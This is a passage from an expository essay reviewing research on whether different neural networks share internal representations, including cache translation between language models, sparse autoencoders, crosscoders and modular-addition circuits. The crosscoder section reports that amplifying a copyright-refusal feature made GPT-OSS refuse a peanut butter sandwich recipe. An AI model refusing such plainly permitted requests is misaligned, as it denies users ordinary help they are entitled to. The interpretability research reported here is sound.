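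*a*ₙ = *e*^(*q*·*k*ₙ/√*d*) / Σₘ *e*^(*q*·*k*ₘ/√*d*)

where *d* is the length of the key, and the layer retrieves the weighted sum of the values, Σ *a*ₙ*v*ₙ. With two stored tokens whose scores *q*·*k*/√*d* are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The model never looks at the text again, only at the keys and values. Anyone who could write suitable keys and values into the cache could therefore make the model continue as if it had read a passage it never saw.

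The cache of one model is not normally suitable for another. The two may have different numbers of layers and vectors of different lengths, and may split words differently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, handle this as follows:

1. The sender reads the text and stores its cache.
2. The translator strips out the part of each key that marks the token's position, since models encode positions in their own ways.
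3. It pairs each layer of the receiver with the sender's layer at the same relative depth. If the sender has 28 layers and the receiver 36, the receiver's layer 18 gets the sender's layer 14.
4. Small trained networks convert each key and value to the receiver's format, and a learned weight sets how much each group of them counts.
5. The translator adds the receiver's own position marks, and the receiver writes its answer.

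The small translator networks learn in two phases. In the first, both models read the same text, and the translator learns to turn the sender's cache into the receiver's. This is a large-scale version of Yudkowsky's shared apple example. In the second, the translator learns to produce caches that let the receiver answer correctly.

The receiver's performance depends heavily on whether it has also read the text. Cache-to-Cache, an earlier method by Tianyu Fu and colleagues, combines the caches of two models that have read the same input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested how much a cache contributes in that situation by using one model, Qwen3-4B, as both sender and receiver, so that no translation was needed. They deleted all but 10 of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 88.3% if the receiver could read the question. If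 it could not, accuracy stayed low even when they kept 150 groups. A receiver that has read the question may do well with very little help from the sender, so its accuracy is weak evidence that much content has passed between models.

### What cache translators have achieved

Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, ran the cleanest test of Yudkowsky's claim about identical source code. They trained two 200-million-weight Gemma-2 models on the same mixture of texts, starting from different random weights. One model read the beginning of a passage, and the other predicted the rest from the first model's cache.

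| Receiver's cache | Loss, first model | Loss, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 3.089 | 3.117 |
| The other model's, copied directly | 4.941 | 3.967 |
| The other model's, after a linear map | 3.090 | 3.110 |
| The other model's, after the largest trained translator | 3.056 | 3.076 |

Copying the second model's cache directly into the first failed badly, even though the two caches have the same dimensions. The first model's loss rose by 1.85, so it typically gave the right token about a sixth of the probability it would have given with its own cache. Yudkowsky was right that two such systems encode their content differently. However, a linear map removed this increase in loss completely. The map had 269 million adjustable parameters, more than either model has weights, but it could only combine the numbers in the cache linearly.

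In the last row of the table, the model predicts better with a translated cache than with its own. The translator probably added something, because a translated cache can hardly be a better record of the text for this model than the one it made itself. Dery and colleagues also found that sending a model's own cache into the shared format and back improved its predictions. The trained translator was therefore doing some language modelling of its own, as expected from the objection to stitching. The linear map gives cleaner evidence that the two models hold similar content.

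Their system gives each model one translator into a shared format and one out of it. Ten models would need 20 translators, compared with 90 for direct translation between every pair. To test whether the format was common to all the models, they built it with three, then trained translators for a fourth using only two of the original three. The fourth could exchange caches with the remaining model almost as well as with those two. The format is a small example of the special language that Yudkowsky thought AIs would need.

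The shared format worked poorly with larger and more varied models. *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 models with 3 or 4 billion weights. The receiver had to answer questions about a passage that only the sender had read. Averaged over the six pairings of different models, it answered about 11% correctly with the shared format and about 37% with a version of Cache-to-Cache, which was being used outside the conditions it was designed for. Many of the shared format's scores were zero, even on yes-or-no questions, so in those cases the receiver was not producing usable answers.

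Lee and colleagues' own method, which uses several translators and chooses among them for each token, scored 57.6%, about 95% of what the receivers scored when given the passage itself. They also found that the layer where the translation enters the receiver matters, because errors introduced at an early layer can grow through many later layers, while few layers remain to correct errors introduced late. They therefore train the translator to keep the receiver's later layers close to the states they would have had if the receiver had processed the text itself.

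Gemma scored only 23.5% on a four-choice test of general knowledge when it read the material itself, which is no better than guessing, so matching that score with a translation is not evidence that the translation works. The clearest loss came when Gemma was the sender. On questions about medical research, Llama's accuracy fell from 71.7% to 44.3%, and Qwen's from 59.3% to 45.0%.

Other studies compared caches with ordinary text, in which one model writes a message and the other reads it. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models that each held only part of the evidence needed to answer a question. A translator reads a summary of both caches and makes small corrections to the receiver's cache. The average score was 52.4, compared with 48.9 for text, and the whole process was 6.8 times as fast, mainly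 because the sender didn't have to write a message.

| Study | Models | Training of the translator | Accuracy | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dery and colleagues | Gemma-2, 100 to 400 million weights | 50,000 steps, predicting the rest of a text | Loss equal to or slightly better than with the receiver's own cache | No comparison with text |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3, 3 to 4 billion | Matching the receiver's own states and predicting answers | 57.6%, about 95% of the score for reading the passage | Memory nearly constant as the number of models grew from 2 to 16 |
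| Liu and colleagues | Nine pairings of Qwen, Gemma and Llama | Predicting correct answers | 52.4, against 48.9 for text | 6.8 times as fast as text |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Six pairings of Qwen3 models, and Mistral to Qwen | For Qwen3, 30,000 steps matching caches, then 2,000 on answers | Better than text in all 18 Qwen3 comparisons on familiar tasks when both models had read the question | Less estimated computation than text |

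When the Qwen3 receiver had not seen the question, Chen, Zhang and colleagues' method beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 comparisons.

The translators' advantage over text may come from their training rather than from models exchanging thoughts better than words. The translators were trained to produce correct answers, while the models that exchanged text had no extra training. Liu and colleagues' results show how much this may matter. When both sender and receiver were the same Qwen model, their translator scored 51.2 and text scored 45.4. Two copies of one model need no translation, so this advantage can't come from overcoming a difference between their concepts. The translator's lead was no larger between different models. From Gemma to Qwen, it scored 51.3 and text scored 45.9, and from Qwen to Gemma, both scored 43.0. The advantage in speed is more certain, since it comes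 from skipping the writing.

Some methods need no training. KVComm, which Lee and colleagues describe, passes selected layers of one model's cache to another unchanged, so the two models must have compatible structures. Dery and colleagues' result for direct copying suggests that such a method can be expected to work only if the models have related weights as well as compatible dimensions.

### Does a trained translator count against the 2008 claim?

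The need for a translator supports parts (a) and (b) of Yudkowsky's claim, which concern different internal forms, because even models with the same code and the same kind of data could not use each other's caches without conversion.

The ease of conversion counts against his view that exchange would be difficult. A linear map was enough for models of the same design. Conversion is harder between different designs, as he said in claim (c), and simple methods that work within a family can fail completely between families. But Lee and colleagues' method lost little accuracy between families, averaging 58.8% when sender and receiver were the same model and 57.6% when they were different.

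A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that building a translator for every pair of models is the sort of trouble he had in mind, and that it may take at least as much computation as learning again. This is a fair point for very small models. Dery and colleagues trained their translators for 50,000 steps on batches of at least 256 texts, each up to 512 tokens long, or as many as 6.6 billion tokens. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per weight, a model with 200 million weights needs about 4 billion tokens for all its training. But developers train larger models like Qwen3 on trillions of tokens, and the 32,000 steps that Chen, Zhang and colleagues used add very little to that.

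The better reply is that a cache mostly holds what a model has just read. The sender could have passed on the same passage as text, and the receiver could have interpreted it using its own knowledge. Yudkowsky was asking about what a system has learned over its whole existence, which is stored in weights that none of these methods transfers.

Dery and colleagues came closest to doing so with soft prompts. A soft prompt is a short list of vectors, adjusted through training, that makes a model behave in a desired way, such as telling a certain kind of story, without changing its weights. They trained soft prompts on one model, then trained translators to convert them for another model that had started from different random weights. After training on 5,800 such tasks, the translators could convert soft prompts for 200 new ones. The second model did far better with these than with untrained prompts,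 and almost as well as with soft prompts trained for it directly. This transfers learned skills between models, though a soft prompt can only bring out abilities the receiving model already has.

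## Do separate networks build the same features and circuits?

The maps described so far convert whole internal states, so they could work even if no part of one network matched any part of another. Researchers can compare networks in more detail by checking whether each has a feature for apples (a unit or direction that responds to them) and whether later layers use that feature in the same way.

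*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) claimed that neural networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. The last claim became known as the universality hypothesis. A circuit is a small group of features, with the weights between them, that does a recognisable job. The early evidence for universality came from image networks, many of which have units that respond to curves. Researchers have since found some circuits repeatedly in language models too. One is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it.

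### Single neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis on neurons, the individual entries of a layer's vector. They chose conditions that favoured it, using five GPT-2 models with the same design and training data that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran all five on 100 million tokens of text and correlated each neuron's activity with that of every neuron in the other models.

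With tens of thousands of candidates, a neuron's best match will correlate with it fairly well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also correlated each neuron with random mixtures of the other models' neurons, and subtracted the best of these correlations from the best real one. A neuron that averaged 0.80 with its real matches and 0.25 with the mixtures would score 0.55. They counted neurons scoring above 0.5 as universal, though they acknowledge that no principled cutoff exists. About 1.3% of neurons passed in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and about 4% in GPT-2 small.

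The few universal neurons usually have a clear meaning. Some respond to words that begin with a particular letter, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training. They appeared early, over 80% of them remained universal from one stage to the next, and removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

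The low share does not show that the networks have different features. Rotating network A's points in the fruit example by 45 degrees would move the apple from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and the car from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron, which had responded to the car and not to the apple, would now give the same value for both, although the geometry would be unchanged. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so two models may have the same feature but spread it over their neurons differently.

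### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder looks for features that are spread over many neurons. It is a small neural network that takes an internal state *h* of a larger one and computes

*z* = *σ*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Here *z* is a long list of feature strengths, *σ* is a function that keeps them from being negative, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction of *h* from *z*. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Some versions do this with a penalty, and the TopK version keeps only the *k* largest. If a state were 0.9 times an "apple" direction plus 0.4 times a "plural" direction, a good autoencoder would output those two strengths and zeros for thousands of other features.

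Two networks can be compared by training a sparse autoencoder on each and counting the features that match, but only if autoencoders trained on the same network learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that they often don't. They trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random initialization. They paired the features to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the weights that detect the feature and for the weights that write it back. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, using autoencoders with 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

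Many of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Both dictionaries described the same network, so the mismatch must come from the autoencoders that produced them. An overlap of only 30% between the dictionaries of two different language models would therefore be no evidence that the models differ. However, autoencoders are themselves neural networks, and two with identical code and data divided the same material into partly different categories. This goes further than the difference in internal form in Yudkowsky's apple story.

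Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the extent of this disagreement by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checking how often each feature of one reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8%. An older type of autoencoder that uses a penalty had almost no unstable features, but it rebuilt the states less accurately.

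Other studies give very different figures. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), fewer than 4% of features had a unique match between two autoencoders trained on the same Gemma 3 or Llama model. Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches when they switched from pairing each feature with its nearest counterpart to strict one-to-one pairing. The figures therefore probably differ more because of the models and how the autoencoders were trained than because of the matching rule.

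The stable features, those that reappear, also contribute most to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the rebuilt states worsened these predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation, capital letters or parts of words.

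Some features may be unstable because autoencoders can describe the same region of a space using different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Many different pairs of directions can describe every point in a plane, so each autoencoder could use a different pair. The 80 other features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also covered much the same region of the space, even though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature.

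Studies that compare whole sets of features across different language models also find more agreement than one-to-one matching suggests. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) paired features that were active on the same text in different models and found that the paired features were arranged similarly relative to each other. Because the method first selects features that have a counterpart, the result applies only to those and can't show how many features have none. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found strikingly similar large-scale internal structure in four language models with different random starts, but one cluster of tokens separated from the rest during training in only some of the models.

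### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the problem of matching two dictionaries by learning a single dictionary for both models. It reads the states of models A and B on the same text and produces one list of feature strengths. Each feature has two directions, *d*_A for rebuilding A's state and *d*_B for rebuilding B's. Their relative lengths show which model the feature belongs to:

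*R* = ‖*d*_A‖ / (‖*d*_A‖ + ‖*d*_B‖)

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to A.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first study to apply the method to models of different designs. It compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B. An ordinary crosscoder favours shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both models' states reduces the error more than a feature that helps rebuild only one model's. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average *R* of only 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore built a version that reserves part of the dictionary for each model and prevents the features in that part from helping to rebuild the other model's states.

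In their main comparison, the researchers reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model and left 90% to be shared. They chose these settings themselves, so the percentages don't measure how much Llama and Qwen have in common. The ordinary crosscoder pushes features towards being shared, and the new version forces a fixed number to be exclusive, so neither can show how many features really belong to only one model.

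The reserved features still show what kinds of difference exist. Qwen's section contained 6,553 features, of which 5,129 were active and had explanations that another AI model could use to recognise matching text. Llama's had 4,133 such features. One Qwen feature concerned political dissent and human rights in China. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced government propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Other Qwen features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. A Llama feature concerned American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made the model assert that the United States was superior to other countries. In the second pair of models, GPT-OSS had a feature that controlled whether it refused requests on copyright grounds. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened this feature, the model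 refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter sandwich.

They checked these features in several ways:

- **Transfer.** They fitted a separate linear map between the models, translated each feature and used it to steer the other model. An AI judge compared the effects on a scale from 1 to 5. The political and copyright features got the highest score for exclusivity, meaning that the translated version had no similar effect.
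- **Effect on answers.** On 30 prompts about China or the United States, steering with the Chinese or American feature strongly changed answers in its own model and had almost no effect in the other.
- **Repetition.** They trained the crosscoder three times. The broad Chinese feature appeared every time, the American one appeared twice, and most of the narrower Chinese ones appeared once or twice.
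- **Known answers.** In artificial data where they knew which concepts were exclusive, the new crosscoder found more of them than the ordinary one did, but it usually also produced more false alarms.

False alarms seem to be common in the real models too. Both reserved sections contained features for hacking, violence, sexual content and medical misinformation, which can hardly be exclusive to either model. A random sample of features with the highest exclusivity score included hiking trails and winter weather for Llama, and leap years and building materials for Qwen. One feature, for floating islands, made Llama describe a floating resort, while the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen surely has some way of representing islands, so the linear map may have failed on a rare subject, as the stitching maps described earlier failed on Latvian.

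Jiralerspong and Bricken say that their results are about representations, not concepts. Llama can discuss Chinese censorship well, but it seems to have no single direction that has the same effect as Qwen's. The best-supported differences are in how the models respond to a subject, which developers can shape in later training. These differences are much weaker evidence that either model has a category the other cannot form.

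### Adding numbers on a circle

Researchers can describe a circuit most completely when the task is very small. One popular task is addition modulo *p*, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by *p*. A 12-hour clock works this way, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small transformer does this. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, showed that the method is a special case of a more general one, which also covers operations such as combining two rearrangements of a list. For addition, it works as follows:

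1. The network places each number *a* on a circle, at the point (cos *ωa*, sin *ωa*), where *ω* = 2π*k*/*p*. The whole number *k* is the frequency, which sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes.
2. It combines the two points using the rules cos *ω*(*a* + *b*) = cos *ωa* cos *ωb* − sin *ωa* sin *ωb* and sin *ω*(*a* + *b*) = sin *ωa* cos *ωb* + cos *ωa* sin *ωb*. This adds the two angles.
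3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos *ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

On the clock with *k* = 1, the number 9 lies at 270 degrees and 5 at 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, but 3 scores almost as high, with cos 30° = 0.87. Networks therefore use several frequencies and add the scores. When *k* = 5 is included, the answer 2 has a total score of 2 and no other answer scores more than 1.

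*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, described networks that seemed to do the sum differently. The method above is the "clock". In the "pizza" method, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the formula:

midpoint = cos(*ω*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*ω*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*ω*(*a* + *b*)/2))

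For 9 and 5, the midpoint is at 210 degrees and half the circle's radius from the centre. Later steps double the angle to 420 degrees, which again gives 2. The score for each answer *c* is |cos(*ω*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*), so the right answer scores only 0.5. When the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and that frequency contributes almost nothing. The clock's scores do not depend on the distance between the numbers. The pizza method is easier for ordinary layers to compute because it needs only absolute values, whereas the clock has to multiply its inputs.

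A transformer's attention step sets how much information the model takes from each earlier token. Zhong and colleagues associated the clock algorithm with networks that learn these amounts and the pizza algorithm with networks where the amounts are fixed. They also found both algorithms within single networks. Networks with the same data and task had apparently learned different algorithms, which was evidence against universality.

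### One algorithm or several?

Two later studies, largely by the same team, argue that the difference is superficial. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets. In the networks, each neuron is active for a set of possible answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. Neurons with different frequencies are active for different sets, and the correct answer gets the most support from them combined.

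McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. When they replaced the neurons with the waves their theory predicts, many of the networks kept perfect accuracy. In transformers, the layers after the first needed a more complicated kind of wave. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of *p*, as the theory predicts.

McCracken and colleagues compare this general account to a standard method of searching a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. Any two neural networks that add correctly will look alike if the description is vague enough. But this account is informative because the networks could have worked otherwise, for example by memorising every sum, and because it predicts how many frequencies they will use.

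In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They looked at the neurons for one frequency in the layer after attention. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions, and the points formed a disc, as the pizza method predicts. The clock network was also most active when its two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza method. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in such networks.

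The same study found a different shape in a network that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, instead of added or passed through attention. Its points formed a torus, the surface of a ring, and needed four dimensions. Adding the coordinates in pairs turns the torus into the disc, so the two shapes are closely related, but the difference in design still changed the geometry.

Researchers can also disagree about how the same kind of network works. Chughtai and colleagues thought that networks trained to combine rearrangements of a list used the general method they had described. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later trained networks under identical conditions and concluded that the networks used a different method, based on sets like those in the remainder theorem. Some apparent differences between networks may therefore come from how researchers interpret them.

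### Same method, different features

Even if all these networks use one algorithm, they don't have the same features. Chughtai and colleagues distinguished strong universality, in which similar training always produces the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which networks implement common principles in somewhat arbitrary ways. They found evidence for the weak form and against the strong one, because the frequencies a network used and the order in which it learned them varied with its random initialization.

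Whether two networks match therefore depends on the level of description. Gurnee and colleagues ask separately whether networks give the same outputs, follow the same steps, have representations that contain the same information, and have individual components that do the same job. Two addition networks with no frequency in common can give the same answers by the same steps, and the vectors in each network identify the number. But waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of numbers, so a test that matches neurons by their activity would find no counterparts.

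Translating between these networks would also be hard. On a 12-hour clock, the nearest neighbours of 7 are 6 and 8 when *k* = 1, but 0 and 2 when *k* = 5. No linear map turns one circle into the other, and the best linear approximation sends every number to the centre. Using one network's vectors in the other would require a more complicated conversion, such as a table with an entry for each number. This is a small but clear case of two systems that have learned the same thing but group it differently.

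This difference may depend on a special property of the task. If someone multiplies every number on a 12-hour clock by 5, all the sums remain true: 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 3 + 8 = 11. The task therefore doesn't favor one of these frequencies over the other. Churchland thought such symmetries very unlikely in a network of any size. Swapping apples, pears and cars would make many true sentences false, which may be one reason why linear maps work much better between language models than they would between these small networks.

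## Does the agreement come from shared data, shared design or the world?

Language models may agree about apples because the facts about apples are the same for all of them, or because they were trained on the same pages. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, note that the developers of GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi all used parts of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. If overlapping text explains the agreement, two AIs with different experience could still form different categories, as Yudkowsky supposed in 2008. But an AI that learned from quite different data should arrive at the same categories if the world itself leads networks to form them.

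There are at least five candidate causes:

- **Data.** The networks learned from the same texts or pictures.
- **Design.** They have similar architectures. Even untrained transformers agree to some extent.
- **Objective.** They learned to do the same thing, such as predicting the next word.
- **Ancestry.** Their developers started from the same base model, or used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
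- **The world.** The things they learned about have a structure that any good learner will pick up.

Several of these causes seem to contribute, and networks generally agree less when their training data differs more. The effect of descent from a common model is the hardest to judge, because the studies that vary one cause at a time have left it out. It can clearly matter, since the three text encoders descended from BERT could use each other's vectors almost without translation.

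### Shared examples and shared tasks

Li, Vu and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on datasets that shared a fraction *α* of their examples. They varied *α* from 0 to 1 and kept the design, the task and the number of examples the same. For image classifiers and small language models, CKA rose steadily with *α*, on unfamiliar kinds of input as well as familiar ones. The trend was less regular for an autoencoder, which may have been too small to learn much.

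Sharing examples therefore matters, at least in small networks. But even when *α* was 0, both networks learned from the same collection, so both saw frogs, though in different photographs. The experiment provides little evidence about an AI with a different kind of experience.

They varied only the task by training both networks on identical pictures, each combining a shape, a digit and a colour. In the least similar pair, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In the most similar pair, both learned to name all three properties. CKA rose as the tasks became more alike. However, the tasks also became more detailed, going from 8 or 10 categories to 800, so the networks had to keep more of what was in each picture, which may explain some of the rise.

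Mutual information measures how much knowing the degree of overlap helps predict CKA, and is zero when it doesn't help at all. It was 0.36 for shared examples, 0.57 for shared tasks and 0.75 when both increased together. These figures don't show that tasks matter more than examples, because mutual information measures how reliably CKA follows the overlap, not how far it rises, and the experiments used different pictures. In two image collections, however, networks with more classes in common agreed less on familiar pictures when shared examples and tasks increased together.

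### Models that read different languages

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared language models that had no training text in common. It used the Goldfish models, a family of small transformers each trained on a single language. The main comparison covered English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. Each model had 125 million weights and was trained on 1,000 megabytes of text.

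Stray English in the other corpora could have given the models some shared training data, so Zhou and colleagues ran a language-identification program on 5,000 lines from each corpus. At most 0.1% of the lines were English. That amounts to about one megabyte per corpus, less than the five megabytes used to train the smallest Goldfish models.

Each pair of models received the same sentences in translation. In one collection, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled. The agreement also grew as the training text increased from 5 megabytes to 1,000, which suggests that it depends on what the models learned and not just on their common design.

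Next they fitted a rotation from one model's vectors to the other's on about 4,000 translated sentences per pair and tested it on about 1,000 more. The rotation found the right translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. More flexible maps brought the vectors closer to their targets on average but found the right translation only about 81% of the time, perhaps because they distorted the angles used for matching.

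The most demanding test was whether a rotated vector could carry a fact from one model to another:

1. The English model reads "The capital of Japan is", and the researchers record its internal state at the word "Japan" in every layer.
2. They apply the rotation for each layer, without adjusting it for the new task.
3. The German model reads "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" ("The capital of France is"). From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers replace its state at "Frankreich" with the rotated English state.
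4. They check whether the German model now gives the capital of Japan a higher probability than before.

They did this for 870 pairs of countries in each of five receiving languages: French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese.

| State placed in the receiving model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The receiving model's own state for the other country | 76–98% |
| The English model's state, rotated | 66–85% |
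| A random vector with similar statistics | About 50% |
| The English model's state, not rotated | Below 50% |

The first row is a ceiling, because nothing needs translating when a model receives its own state. In German, the rotated state succeeded 85% of the time against a ceiling of 98%. Zhou and colleagues counted a success whenever the intended capital became more probable, even if the model would still have named another city, though they describe this as flipping the model's prediction. Chance on this measure is 50%, so the German result keeps about 73% of the ceiling's advantage over chance. They also chose the starting layer separately for each language to get good results. When they fixed the layer and tried seven kinds of fact between English and German, the rotated state beat the random vector on all seven, and by a clear margin on the four with the most examples.

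The Goldfish models share an architecture and an objective, so Zhou and colleagues also compared five models of about a billion weights from different research groups. CKA averaged 0.71, versus 0.18 after shuffling. This comparison is weaker evidence about language because their audit covered only the Goldfish corpora, and the training data for Minerva, the Italian model, contained about as much English as Italian.

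The study shows that models can agree without having read the same text, but their agreement may still come partly from what the corpora have in common, rather than from the world alone. Web pages in German and Japanese report many of the same events, and some are translations. A page translated from English keeps the original author's way of dividing up the subject, but an audit that looks for English lines would miss it. People also wrote nearly all of the text in the corpora, and people everywhere have similar bodies and needs.

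Related languages also agreed more. CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Of the factors Zhou and colleagues tested, difference in sentence structure best predicted low agreement. If only the world mattered, this difference should have no effect. But speakers of related languages often live near each other and write about similar things, and geographical distance also predicted lower agreement, so the study can't separate the effects of grammar and subject matter.

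### Different pictures and different designs

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) tested a sharper change of experience in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained three image networks with the same design on 10 million unlabelled pictures each. One learned from everyday photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells.

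The researchers compared the networks with human brains rather than with each other. They scanned people's brains as they looked at photographs, then fitted a linear map to predict the brain activity from a network's vectors for the same photographs. Training improved the predictions for all three networks, and the network trained on everyday photographs gave the best ones. The satellite and cell networks may have become somewhat brain-like because edges and textures occur in every kind of picture. This supports the idea that networks learn some of the same things from very different data. But two networks could each become more like a brain without becoming more like each other, because they could match different aspects of brain activity.

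Raugel and colleagues also varied network size and length of training. In this family of networks, training mattered much more than size. Training their largest network, which has 7 billion weights, raised the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity from 0.03 to 0.09. Between networks of 21 million and 1.1 billion weights, the average rose only from 0.096 to 0.107. These averages cover the whole cortex, and the correlation at the best-matched location reached 0.45.

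Networks with different designs can agree strongly if they learn from the same data, as Pythia, Mamba and RWKV did after training on the same text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question on world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. In each model, a fixed image network, the encoder, turned each frame into vectors, and a predictor learned to estimate the vectors for the next frame. The models differed only in their encoders. All the predictors had the same design and learned in the same five simulated settings, such as a maze and a table with a block to push.

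After one pass through the training data, most predictors agreed less with each other than their encoders did, so the predictors had not simply copied the agreement from their input. By the tenth pass, neighbour overlap had usually risen again, even though the predictors had generally not become more like their own encoders. The shared objective therefore seems to have created some new agreement. In longer training, the scores rose and fell.

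One predictor, which used ResNet, did not converge with the others. ResNet is an older kind of image network that applies small filters across a picture, while the other encoders were transformers. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture. But the ResNet model was also much worse at the tasks. It pushed the block successfully 26% of the time, compared with 68% to 90% for the others. The hypothesis that good models converge also predicts that a weak one won't, so this result can't show that design caused the gap.

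### Molecules, materials and brain recordings

Scientific models are a better test of whether agreement extends beyond human text and photographs. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of letters, and others received its atoms' positions in space. These two groups agreed more than language and vision models had in Huh and colleagues' study. For the small molecules in this test, the string determines most of the shape, so the two kinds of input differ less than a picture and its caption.

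Models that predicted a material's energy more accurately also agreed more with the best model, which is some evidence that physics makes their representations more alike. But Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on familiar materials, training data shaped the representations more than design did. Models with different architectures trained on the same dataset agreed more than models with the same architecture trained on different datasets. Models trained on different datasets often captured different information about the same molecules.

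The pattern reversed on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers gave large, complex molecules to models trained mostly on materials. Nearly all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information and now clustered by architecture. Overall agreement rose, while agreement about which molecules were near neighbours fell. The models agreed because they were missing the same things. Similarly, two networks that represented only a molecule's size would agree almost perfectly but contain very little information about it.

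High agreement on unfamiliar inputs therefore suggests that networks have found the structure of the world only if they also perform well. Conversely, a model called MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules accurately but agreed only weakly with other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it had settled on a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, since one of those other models did much better on a broader test. MACE-OFF had also learned from different data. It is the closest case here to a competent network with categories of its own, but a low similarity score doesn't rule out a translation between its categories and those of other models.

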